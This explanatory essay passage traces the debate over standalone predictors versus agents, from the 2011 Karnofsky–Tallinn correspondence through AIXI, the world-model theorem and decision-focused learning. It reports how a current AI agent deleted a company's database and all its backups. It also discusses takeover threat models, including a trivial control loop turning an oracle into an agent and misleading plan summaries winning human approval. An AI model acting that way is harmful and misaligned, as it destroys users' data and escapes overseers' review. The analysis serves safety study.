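# Standalone and agent-embedded predictors: what pushes AI designers towards each

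## Predictors, oracles, tools and agents

A predictor is a system that takes data and a question and returns a forecast or a probability. Examples include a weather model and a program that reads a patient's scans and gives the odds that a tumour will come back. If the designer leaves people to read the forecasts and decide what to do about them, it is a standalone predictor, and no part of the system chooses actions to reach a goal. If the designer puts it inside a larger program that consults the forecasts, picks an action and carries it out, it is an embedded predictor. Writers on advanced AI have argued for well over a decade about which kind designers have reason to build. The answer matters because an embedded predictor can lead to actions that no person looked at first.

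Route planning illustrates the difference. A navigation app contains a predictor that estimates the travel time for a given route in current traffic. The app adds a search that compares the predicted times for many routes and displays the quickest, which the driver can take, change or ignore. A self-driving car could use the same predictor and search, then steer itself along the route. The car would be a modest utility-maximising agent, meaning a system that selects the actions with the highest expected score on some measure of outcomes, called its utility function. For the car, this might be minutes saved, with heavy penalties for collisions. The predictor becomes part of an agent through a control loop, the code around it that proposes actions, scores their predicted outcomes, carries out the best one and repeats.

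### The 2011 exchange

The dispute in its current form began with a charity evaluation. GiveWell, co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, researches where donations do the most good. The Singularity Institute (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would stay compatible with human welfare however capable it became. On its blog in June 2010, GiveWell (2010) granted that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but did not rate the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

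In a phone call in May 2011, Karnofsky raised his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who thought the Institute's work valuable. Dario Amodei, later chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011) covers the call and the six weeks of email that followed.

If engineers can build a computer that calculates the outcome of each possible action, Karnofsky asked, why not have it report the results instead of acting on them? A system restricted to answering questions was already known as an oracle AI. Tallinn answered that the calculating would itself have to be safe, since a powerful enough system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check its answer. Karnofsky didn't see why it would do that. He thought computers might overtake people at forecasting as they had at arithmetic, practically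 overnight and just by running known procedures faster. On 13 May he wrote the machine as two lines of code, one that calls a prediction function on some data and a hypothetical action, and one that prints the result.

Tallinn conceded that such a program need not have any drive to improve itself, but he worried about how easily it could be changed, since anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to the oracle. In his example, the master repeatedly queries the oracle for which packets to send over the internet to strip the atmosphere of oxygen. The master is a control loop that needs almost no intelligence of its own, because the predictor supplies it.

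Karnofsky compared his machine to Google Maps, which gives directions and leaves the driving to you. Hooking the car up to it, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". (Plenty of reasonable people have since hooked up the car.)

### The "Google Maps AGI", line by line

On 18 May Karnofsky spelled the design out in pseudocode and named it the Google Maps AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system at or above human level across intellectual tasks generally. With some names shortened, the program is this:

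```
U = construct_utility_function(request)
for each action a in A:
    outcome = prediction_function(a, D)
    if U(outcome) > best_score:
        best_score = U(outcome)
        best = a
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function *U*, a rule that gives any outcome a score. For the request "get me to the airport", *U* might be the negative of the travel time. Karnofsky assumed only a human-level understanding of what the user wants.

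The loop then works through *A*, the set of possible actions. For each one, `prediction_function` takes the action and a dataset *D* and returns the outcome the action would lead to. *U* scores that outcome, and the program keeps the action if it beats the best so far. Both *A* and *D* stay fixed throughout; the program never goes out to gather anything. When the loop finishes, it holds

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U(f(a, D))$$

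where *f* is the prediction function. (If *f* returns probabilities for several outcomes instead of a single outcome, the probability-weighted average of *U* takes the place of its single value. That average is the "expected" score in the definition of an agent.)

The last line, `report(best)`, passes the winning action to a display, which breaks it into parts and shows the predicted consequences at different times and under different assumptions. Replacing it with `execute(best)` turns the program into an agent without changing anything above that line. If the whole program then repeats with fresh data on each pass, it becomes a full control loop. Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be rather trivial. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely". His reservation was that a program able only to send packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human.

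They also disagreed about where in the program to look for danger. Karnofsky asked which function worried Tallinn, and pointed out that only `prediction_function` had to do anything beyond the people and computers of the day. Tallinn picked that one. Karnofsky pictured it as the human way of predicting, copied onto better hardware, and people manage to weigh up an action without performing it. Tallinn complained that the function had become a rug with every potential problem swept under it. The pseudocode can't settle this, since it specifies what `prediction_function` returns and leaves open how the function gets there. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, counted four such unexplained parts in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), the search and the display among them.)

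Only one line of code separates the tool from the agent, and how much safety that line adds depends on how well `report` displays the plans. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, observed that the most efficient plan a very capable system finds won't simply be "kill all humans", even if carrying it out would have that result. It will be a list of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. The person choosing between plans has to rely on the summaries, so a misleading summary could get a terrible plan approved. Armstrong thought the ability to summarise well was nearly the entire problem.

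### Tool AI as the default

A year later, in May 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. In its second objection, reposted separately on the forum LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he gave the design its lasting name, tool AI, meaning a system that calculates and displays options but does not execute them. He reduced the pseudocode to two steps. Tool and agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent.

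Karnofsky went further and called tool AI "our default picture of how AGI will work". He based this mainly on existing software. Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka all show their results to a person. IBM's Watson gave its answers directly on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with scores. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any.

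The argument from existing software is only partly right. As Yudkowsky noted in his reply, a computer reallocates its memory, a car applies stability control and a trading program places orders, all without asking anyone. These examples weaken the claim that software *usually* runs as a tool, but mostly leave intact the claim that it *can*. A trading program could display its orders and wait for approval, but its owners don't want that because the opportunity would be gone by the time anyone had read the screen. The default therefore depends at least as much on what builders and buyers gain from each design as on what is technically possible.

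The 2011 correspondence had already reached a similar point. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's view as three conditions: the first AGI would be a planning tool, *and* it would have no harmful side effects, *and* nobody would use it to build an AGI of another kind. Tallinn put the chance of all three holding at less than 10% based on the number of "ands" alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky said that wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought their remaining disagreement had more to do with philosophy and with guesses about how people would use such a system than with computer science.

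### Three systems under one name

Karnofsky's two programs do different jobs, though he offered both as descriptions of a machine that only reports. The two-line program of 13 May is a pure forecaster, which takes an action from a person and returns what would follow from it. The Google Maps AGI is a planning oracle, which takes a goal from a person, searches for actions and reports the best one. An agent also carries out the chosen action. A driver would ask the forecaster "How long does the coast road take?", ask the oracle "What's the quickest way?" and tell the agent "Take me there."

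Much of a planning oracle's appeal is that it can return an option nobody thought of, whereas a pure forecaster only assesses options that somebody did. But the oracle picks that option for its high score. If the utility function leaves out something people care about, or the predictor is wrong about some unusual plan, the search may well choose a plan that scores highly because of that flaw. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a December 2014 reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes a related point about a program that is given your intended action and describes the major consequences. Such a program selects its descriptions for accuracy, regardless of their effects.

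The guide also distinguishes two kinds of search that "planning" can cover. One program might look for a plan that would produce a great many paperclips if somebody followed it. Another might look for a string of text that leads to a great many paperclips once somebody reads it. The first program can rank a plan highest even if the plan is so repellent that no one would adopt it, so nothing in the search favours making the plan sound attractive. The second program selects for persuasion. It is an agent because it chooses its output for the effect that output will have on the world, even though all it can do is display text on a screen.

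### Bostrom's classes

In one of his emails, Tallinn borrowed a classification from Bostrom's then-unpublished book. An oracle answers questions, a genie fulfils wishes, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. The published book (2014) also discusses tools, which it defines as systems not designed for goal-directed behaviour. The classes are sorted below by who does which job.

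| Class | Who chooses the goal | Who searches for a plan | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A person, question by question | The system if the question asks for a plan, otherwise a person | A person |
| Genie | A person, one command at a time | The system | The system, which then waits for the next command |
| Sovereign | The designers, in advance | The system | The system, without waiting for commands |
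| Tool | A person | The system or a person | Usually a person |

The "usually" in the last row allows for cases like the hypothetical program in *Superintelligence 15*, the same reading group's guide to the earlier part of the chapter. The program runs by itself, continually reading scientific papers and producing popular science books, without steering towards any particular outcome.

These classes overlap, and two authors who both write "oracle" may mean quite different machines. For Bostrom, an oracle could be a tool with no goals or a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Karnofsky rejected the second kind. The oracles he had read about were either hostile systems locked in a box or systems with a carefully designed wish to be helpful, whereas his tool had no driving utility function. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies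 oracles as a kind of genie, treating question answering as one more limited task.

Bostrom thought that each class could more or less emulate the others, so they could ultimately do nearly the same things but differ in how people might control them. For instance, a genie that describes its plan and waits for approval before acting is close to an oracle that makes plans and can also carry them out. He also wanted genies to follow the intention behind a command rather than its literal wording. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) applies this concern to current AI agents, one of which ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups.

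### What the designer trades

Since a single line of code can turn one design into the other, the choice between them depends on what each requires and what it can do. The first consideration is complexity. A standalone predictor seems simpler, because an agent needs a predictor and other parts.

Performance covers the quality of the predictions, the quality of the decisions people or programs base on them, and the speed of the whole process. Armstrong thought tools very effective for finding a route between towns, and agents much more useful for complex plans that require research and experiments. Relying on people also slows a system down. Tallinn expected groups running rival systems to feel enormous pressure to cut the time each system spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed there would be pressure but did not think it very relevant, since he expected whoever switched on such a system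 first to win outright.

That expectation shows that even the tool's chief advocate did not think it harmless. He thought a tool AGI would be far safer than an agent because a person sees each plan before anything happens. But he also called it enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a human using it to take over the world than about someone connecting it to a paperclip maximiser. *Superintelligence 15* reports that Bostrom was similarly cautious, and doubted that the classes have an obvious order of safety once the danger of depending on a single human is taken into account.

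Safety and performance conflict most directly over reviewing plans, because review takes time and a builder who skips it moves faster. Several people had given Karnofsky this argument as a reason to expect agents. He replied in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* that a programmer greedy enough to release an unsafe agent would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would have to be security measures that keep people from launching such an agent.

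## Whether a predictor alone is simpler to build than an agent

An agent seems to need everything a predictor has, plus other parts. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the 2012 essay in which Karnofsky named tool AI, one reader worried that an oracle might choose its announcements to make them come true. Another replied that only an unusual design would do this, one that tries out possible answers and scores each by how accurate it would turn out to be. Such a design would have a powerful predictor as one of its parts, so an engineer "could have just used the predictor in the first place". The second reader called this argument speculative and didn't want to push it too far.

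The comment was about one odd kind of oracle, but the reasoning covers any utility-maximising agent that works by predicting. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. A capable utility-maximising agent contains a powerful predictor.
2. An engineer can build and use that predictor without building the rest of the agent.
3. The rest of the agent makes the system more complicated.
4. Engineers who can get what they want from the simpler system will build that one.

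If all four hold, most engineers will stop at the predictor. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "simpler" means. One program can be simpler than another because it is shorter, takes people less work to develop, needs less computing power, or doesn't require its designers to write down a goal. A predictor alone is simpler in all these ways, but by very different margins. The comparison is unusually clear for two idealised programs, because one contains the other.

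### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is a pure predictor. It takes a string of data and gives the probability of whatever might come next. To do so it considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives the shorter programs more weight:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,T(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

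Here *x* is the data, written as a string of zeros and ones. *T* is a general-purpose computer, *p* is a program for it, and *T(p) = x\** means that the output of *p* begins with *x* (the star stands for anything that follows). The length of the program in bits is ℓ(*p*), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Adding up the weights of all the programs that fit gives *M(x)*. To find the probability that the string *y* comes next, divide:

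$$M(y \mid x) = \frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and one of 15, and they disagree about the next digit. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so its digit gets a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, puts this kind of predictor inside a maximiser. At each step *t* the agent takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. It chooses its next action like this:

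$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_t + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,T(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The final sum is Solomonoff's, except that each program *q* is now a candidate for the agent's whole environment, so it reads in the actions and puts out the observations and rewards. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last step, *m*. To the left of the brackets, each Σ averages over what the world might do, using the weights from the final sum, and each "max" picks the best action in response. The "arg max" returns the action itself instead of its score.

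Everything that makes AIXI an agent fits to the left of that final sum, so the program for the predictor alone is a few lines shorter, much as Karnofsky's two-line forecaster is shorter than his planning loop. The change from *p* to *q* also matters a little. An agent needs a predictor that can predict what would follow from each possible action, and adding that ability to one that only continues a string is part of the extra work.

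### What the search costs

A planner that checks every possible future takes little code but runs slowly. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions, can receive any of 10 observations after each one (counting the reward as part of the observation), and plans 5 steps ahead. Each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 10 × 10 = 100, so five steps give 100⁵, or ten billion, branches. If each branch takes a millisecond to evaluate, one decision takes about 116 days. With a sixth step, it would take nearly 32 years.

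If a person asks a forecaster about one fixed list of five actions, only the observations can vary. That leaves 10⁵ branches, which the forecaster can evaluate at the same speed in under two minutes, far less time than the agent needs.

But the comparison leaves out the work of thinking up the list. There are 100,000 possible lists of five actions, and a person will try perhaps a handful. The forecaster needs less computation because it leaves the search to a person, who is slow and never considers most of the lists. A planning oracle runs the same search as the agent, so a designer can't save computation by choosing it.

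Real planners don't visit every branch either. If the current state of the world contains everything relevant to its future, many branches lead to the same state, and the program can work backwards from the final step. With 20 states and 5 actions, that takes 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 multiplications per step, or 10,000 for a five-step plan. AIXI can't take this shortcut because any detail of its history might turn out to matter. (Nor can anybody run it exactly. The sum over programs never ends, and no general method can tell which programs will ever produce the data. Solomonoff induction has the same defect.)

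Cheap computing also reduces the engineering an agent needs, because much of the cleverness in a planner goes into avoiding branches it lacks the computing power to check. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay imagined that in 2080, a graduate student could build an agent in a week, because $200 would buy enough computing power to make even the crudest approximation of AIXI very effective. The date and the price are guesses.

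### Writing down the goal

Designers hardly need to give a predictor a goal. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather that follows, and designers can use existing records to score many forecasts before the system is put to use. They don't have to specify what kind of weather would be good, though they still choose the data and the questions.

To give AIXI a goal, someone has to build a device that evaluates the results of the agent's work and issues rewards. The agent will pursue whatever that device actually rewards. AIXI's goal appears as simple to specify as a predictor's because the formula contains only the rewards, with no utility function.

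Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, imagined a team that designs a "Friendly" utility function for a very powerful agent and has its reasoning checked by 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people available. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but pointed to a comment by Wei Dai that cryptography researchers keep finding that a proof of security was wrong or proved the wrong thing. The estimate concerns an agent that is free to reshape the world, so it is weak evidence about a warehouse robot. Still, a badly written goal seems likely to do more harm when the agent can do more.

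Only a pure forecaster completely avoids the problem of specifying a goal. The Google Maps AGI first constructs a utility function from the user's request, just as an agent would. But a driver who sees a route to the wrong airport can retype the request. A planning oracle can therefore work with a rougher goal than an agent can, as long as its user can recognise a bad plan.

Critics of the tool idea doubted that leaving out the goal made the rest of the system easy to build. One commenter in the 2012 thread replied that getting the mathematics right for a "tool" isn't much easier than for an agent, even if the word sounds safer. Tallinn had argued similarly in his emails to Karnofsky, writing that an oracle has an implicit goal of giving true answers and that nearly every AI program has sub-functions that maximise something. Karnofsky answered that he had often heard this argument, but that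 it had never made sense to him except for a program designed to rewrite its own code or gather its own data. Karnofsky's argument is stronger for the pseudocode, because its loop maximises a score only over a fixed list and then stops. Neither man could say whether the same was true of a system whose inner workings nobody had written.

### Tallinn's "master function"

Tallinn's main argument against the standalone predictor became that little code is needed to turn it into an agent. That code is a control loop, which he called the "master function" and which Karnofsky conceded would probably be trivial to add.

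Tallinn reached the idea by asking whether a very capable oracle could predict the effects of changing its own source code. If it couldn't, he thought it wasn't really more powerful than the people who made it. If it could, and went ahead with the changes, it would start improving itself and might not stop. Karnofsky's machine could work out the improvements but wouldn't make them. Tallinn called this arrangement inherently unstable, because one person or one bug could connect the machine to a master program that requests code improvements and installs them.

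Karnofsky's reply was mostly about motive. He imagined being the machine's greedy owner and said he would write a different loop from Tallinn's. It would modify the prediction function, calculate a plan for taking over the world, and repeat until the plan was fast and reliable enough. The loop would then end and display the plan to him instead of carrying it out. Above all, he would not want the machine to run freely and change itself beyond recognition. His 2012 essay makes the same point about self-improvement in general, which could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool.

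That answer is reasonable for one careful bad actor, but weaker when many people have access. Suppose 500 people can use a powerful predictor, and each independently has a 1% chance of attaching a loop that takes actions during the year. The chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a small step is hard to prevent when many people can take it.

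If engineers build the system in pieces, the predictor is the hard piece, and a standalone predictor is all they can have while they are working on it. This supports the commenter who said an engineer could stop there. But once the predictor works, adding the short loop that turns it into an agent takes perhaps an afternoon, which supports Tallinn. The simplicity argument is therefore decent evidence about which system comes first, but poor evidence about which one people will be using a year later.

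It also assumes that a prediction is what the engineer wants. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described a different pattern in ordinary office computing. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question, and once the answers prove reliable, lets the program act on them with as little human input as possible, often unattended in the background. "Question-answerer->tool->agent is a natural progression," the administrator wrote. Administrators automate their own work because more work is always waiting, so for them the standalone predictor is a step towards building an agent.

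The same administrator needed long experience and many errors to learn how to keep these small agents from making a mess, and still got surprises. Tallinn likewise warned that even someone trying to take over the world might accidentally wreck it through a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question. A working loop takes an afternoon to build, but one that is safe to leave running may take years. That extra engineering would be a serious reason to stay with a predictor if builders insisted on safety, but it won't deter those who are satisfied with a loop that works.

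Tallinn thought caution made programs more complicated in another way. He wanted any powerful system, and every subsystem in it, to settle for a good enough result instead of the maximum, but he believed a maximiser was algorithmically easier to write. That's doubtful for a single loop, because stopping at the first plan above some threshold takes about one line of code. Getting every part of a large system to do this could well be harder.

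### Whether agents contain predictors

All of this assumes that people write the prediction function themselves and know where it is in the program. Karnofsky expected them to write it by copying the human method. He thought trial and error could work for a game like chess, where a program can simulate the rules, but that using it to develop general intelligence would require a perfect simulation of the world. Tallinn wondered whether it might be easier to start a cycle of self-improvement and sit back "watching the fireworks".

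Engineers now get their most capable systems by training neural networks, and in principle training can reward a network for acting well without anyone ever building a predictor. Researchers call an agent trained this way model-free. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the approach its slogan in 1991 when he wrote that the world is its own best model. If he was right, a capable agent might contain no predictor at all, and there would be nothing for an engineer to have stopped at. (Today's language-model agents are a different case, since they begin as predictors of text.)

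*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against Brooks. It proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals has learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. This world model estimates what follows from each possible action in each situation.

The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the world moves to state *s′* with probability *P*. The theorem assumes that these probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other by some series of actions, and that it has at least two possible actions. The agent also sees the full state of the world and never acts at random.

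The goals are chains of smaller goals, possibly with alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of smaller goals in its longest chain. For every goal up to depth *n*, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

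Given such an agent with *n* greater than 1, an outside observer can use its choices to calculate an estimate of every transition probability. Writing the estimate as *P̂*, the theorem bounds the error:

$$\left| \hat{P} - P \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as goals get deeper (a larger *n*) and as the agent fails less often (a smaller δ). If an agent handles goals of depth 101 but succeeds half as often as the ideal agent (δ = 0.5), and some action has a 50% chance of opening a door, the observer's estimate of that chance will be within 10 percentage points. To get within 1 point at the same failure rate, the agent would have to handle goals of depth about 10,000.

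The estimates are much worse for rare events. For something that happens 1% of the time, the first agent's error bound is about 2 percentage points, so the estimate could be 3% or zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that an imperfect agent need not have learned the unlikely transitions at all. This is a large gap for someone who wants to predict rare disasters.

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and observing which one it chooses. Suppose you want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. You tell the agent that it will press the button 100 times, and that it must first turn left to bet that the door will open at most *k* times, or right to bet that it will open more than *k* times. When *k* is small, a competent agent turns right. As *k* rises, it eventually switches to left. If it switches at around *k* = 70, you can infer that the door opens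 about 70% of the time, even though the agent never stated a probability.

The paper proves separately that short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent cares only about the state that comes immediately after its next action, it can be perfect at every such goal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. To pick the better of two buttons, for example, it only needs to know which is more likely to work, and that ranking can be the same whether the better button works 2% of the time or 90%. An agent has to contain a predictor only when its goals take several steps.

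Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed in 1970, with their "good regulator" theorem, that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller follows a fixed rule. That rule could be to do the same thing in every state, which few people would call a model.

The new theorem covers only agents that observe their whole environment and act deterministically, and few agents do either. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random in environments they can only partly observe. The extended result also holds for less general agents.

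The claim that agents contain a predictor seems sound for agents that pursue a wide range of long-term goals. It fails for thermostats, and the theorem doesn't establish it for a system that does one narrow job well. These limits don't much affect the simplicity argument, which was always about capable agents. Richens and colleagues add that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and possibly much harder. That is close to the commenter's claim that an agent is harder to build than a predictor.

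The theorem also gives Tallinn's position some support. With an accurate world model, a planner can in principle find a good course of action for any well-defined goal without gathering more experience, though in practice the search tends to favor plans that rely on the model's errors. In 2012, one commenter proposed that somebody try to prove the slogan "any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent". Richens and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction, from the agent to the predictor inside it.

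### Getting the predictor out

The simplicity argument uses "contains" in two senses. Karnofsky's pseudocode contains a predictor as a separate component that somebody built and that could be used on its own. A trained network may contain one only in the sense that an observer could work out the probabilities by studying its behaviour for long enough. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports only this second sense. They prove that the information is present but don't claim that the agent uses it to plan.

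Their method extracts the information, at least on a small scale. They randomly generated a world with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, and ran a simplified version of the extraction. For every amount of training they tried, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The extraction still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in line with 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging because real agents also fail completely at some goals.

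A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, but a room with 30 lamps, each on or off, has more than a billion states, and nobody could question an agent about each of them. Whoever questions the agent also has to know the states in advance, and the agent has to accept goals as precise as "at most 70 times out of 100". Richens and colleagues leave methods that would work at scale to future research.

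The main alternative is to look inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, train a second program to read facts about the world, such as the positions of pieces in a board game, from a network's internal activity. This can find knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, which the question-and-answer method may miss. But it usually recovers the current state of the world, and a predictor has to give what comes next. People often supply the labels for training the second program, so it can also be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the second program.

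A predictor extracted from an agent might fail when the environment changes. If two dials always move together, an agent can meet all its goals without knowing which dial drives the other. Its choices then won't reveal which one does, and a predictor recovered from them could be wrong once someone turns one dial by hand. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

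Extraction also starts with a trained agent, whereas the simplicity argument depends on building the predictor first. The commenter's engineer avoids the work of building an agent by building only a predictor. Anyone who extracts a predictor from a trained agent has already done that work, and switching to the predictor alone adds more.

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that some routes to general intelligence might rule out a tool mode, and gave the example of a "black box" copy of a human mind. He didn't think this helped the Singularity Institute's case, because nobody could install a carefully designed utility function in a black box either. A network trained from the start to act is closer to his black box than to his pseudocode. Engineers who want to be able to choose between reporting and acting have to make the world model a separate part before training, so that they can run it without the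 planner.

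## Training a predictor for accuracy or for decisions

Engineers who build a world model as a separate part can train it in two ways. They can fit it to the data as accurately as possible, then leave a planner or a person to decide what to do about its forecasts. Or they can use decision-focused learning, which runs the planner during training and adjusts the predictor until its forecasts lead to good decisions. This second method can lead to better decisions even when the forecasts are less accurate, which gives designers a reason to develop the predictor and the planner together.

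### Two forecasts of one journey

Suppose a driver can take route A, which takes 30 minutes on average, or route B, which takes 32. Model 1 forecasts 33 minutes for A and 31 for B. Its errors are +3 and −1, so its mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Model 2 forecasts 40 minutes for A and 42 for B. Both its errors are +10, so its mean squared error is 100.

By the usual measure of accuracy, model 2 is twenty times worse than model 1. But a driver who follows model 1 takes route B and loses two minutes, while one who follows model 2 takes route A and loses nothing. The choice depends only on the difference between the forecasts for the two routes, and model 2 predicts that difference exactly.

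Other questions need more than the difference. Suppose the driver could also take a train, which needs 36 minutes, or wants to know the chance of arriving within 35. (For the chances below, journey times vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 minutes.)

| Question | Truth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which route is quicker? | A | B | A |
| Is the train quicker than driving? | No | No | Yes |
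| How likely is route A to take under 35 minutes? | 95% | 75% | 5% |

A driver who relied on Model 2 would take the train and waste six minutes. The model's answer to the last question is useless, and might well lead the driver to cancel a meeting that was easy to reach.

This matters a lot to someone selling a standalone predictor, because customers will ask questions the designer never thought of, but it doesn't matter to an agent that only ever chooses between A and B. The designer has to balance how closely the predictor fits one decision against how well it can be reused for many.

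### Scoring the decision

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave decision-focused learning one of its standard formulas. Training always tries to reduce some quantity, called the loss. Ordinary training uses a measure of forecasting error. Theirs uses the extra cost of the decision that the forecast leads to:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - z^*(c)$$

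Here *c* is the list of true costs and *ĉ* the list of predicted ones. The optimiser uses only the predictions to pick the decision *w\*(ĉ)*, so the first term is the true cost of that decision. The second term, *z\*(c)*, is the lowest achievable true cost. The difference is the regret. Model 1 has a regret of 32 − 30 = 2 minutes, and model 2 has none. Multiplying every forecast by ten would not change either figure.

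In one of the paper's examples, a traveller chooses between two roads whose costs depend on a single feature, such as the time of day. The true costs follow curves, but the predictor can only fit straight lines. Ordinary least squares produces two lines that follow the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place, so the traveller takes the wrong road over a range of the feature. Training on the SPO loss produces lines that are far from the data but lead the traveller to the right road every time. Many other pairs of lines that cross between 0.8 and 0.9 on the feature's scale would work equally well. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing the two losses to avoid such odd-looking lines.

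The SPO loss is hard to train on. If you change a forecast slightly, usually nothing happens, and then at some point the optimiser switches routes and the loss jumps. Most training methods work by small improvements and need a slope to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a substitute, SPO+, which is never lower than the true loss and has no jumps. For the two routes above, it works out as

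$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}} = \max(0,\; 2 - 2m)$$

where *m* is the number of minutes by which the model expects A to beat B. Model 1 has *m* = −2 and a loss of 6. Model 2 has *m* = 2 and a loss of zero. In between, each minute of improvement in *m* lowers the loss by 2, until the model gives A a lead of at least one minute. The problem hasn't gone away since: *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) adopts the same substitute for the same reason.

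Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on made-up road grids with 40 roads, where the cost of each road depended on five features. The predictor was always linear, but they varied the true relationship from linear to an eighth-degree polynomial to control how badly a linear predictor fitted it. When the true relationship was close to linear, least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better when the data were noisy. As the mismatch grew, SPO+ generally did better.

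One exception was a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees. With 5,000 training examples, it did about as well as SPO+ on the strongly curved problems, though its training did not take routes into account. With 100 examples, it was nearly always the worst method.

### When separate training wins

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, found that training a predictor on decisions can give worse decisions than training it for accuracy. They studied problems where costs add up linearly, such as routing and shipping, and assumed that the model was well-specified, meaning that some setting of its adjustable numbers matches the truth exactly.

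Their simplest example has one feature and one unknown number, the feature value at which the best decision switches from one extreme to the other. They ran it 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. With separate training, regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. With integrated training, in which the quality of the resulting decisions guides the fit, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^(2/3). Ten times as much data therefore reduced regret about tenfold under separate training and less than fivefold under integrated training.

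Integrated training does worse here because it discards information. Every flip point between two neighbouring observations leads to the same decisions on the training data, so a loss based on decisions is the same for all of them. Training for accuracy can still narrow down the flip point, because every observed cost helps locate the line.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to nonlinear costs. Given a well-specified model and plenty of data, separate training is better in a strong sense, because its regret is no more likely than that of integrated training to exceed any given level. This is because separate training picks the settings that make the observed data most probable, and by a classical result in statistics, no standard method estimates a correct model's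 settings more precisely with large samples.

With a misspecified model, one that can't match the truth at any setting, the ranking reverses. In one of the paper's experiments, a shop must decide how much stock to order. Each unsold unit costs the shop 1, and each unit it runs short costs 5. The best order is large enough to meet demand five times out of six, which for a bell curve means ordering about 0.97 standard deviations more than average demand. Demand for the first product averages 3 units with a standard deviation of 1, so the shop should order about 3.97.

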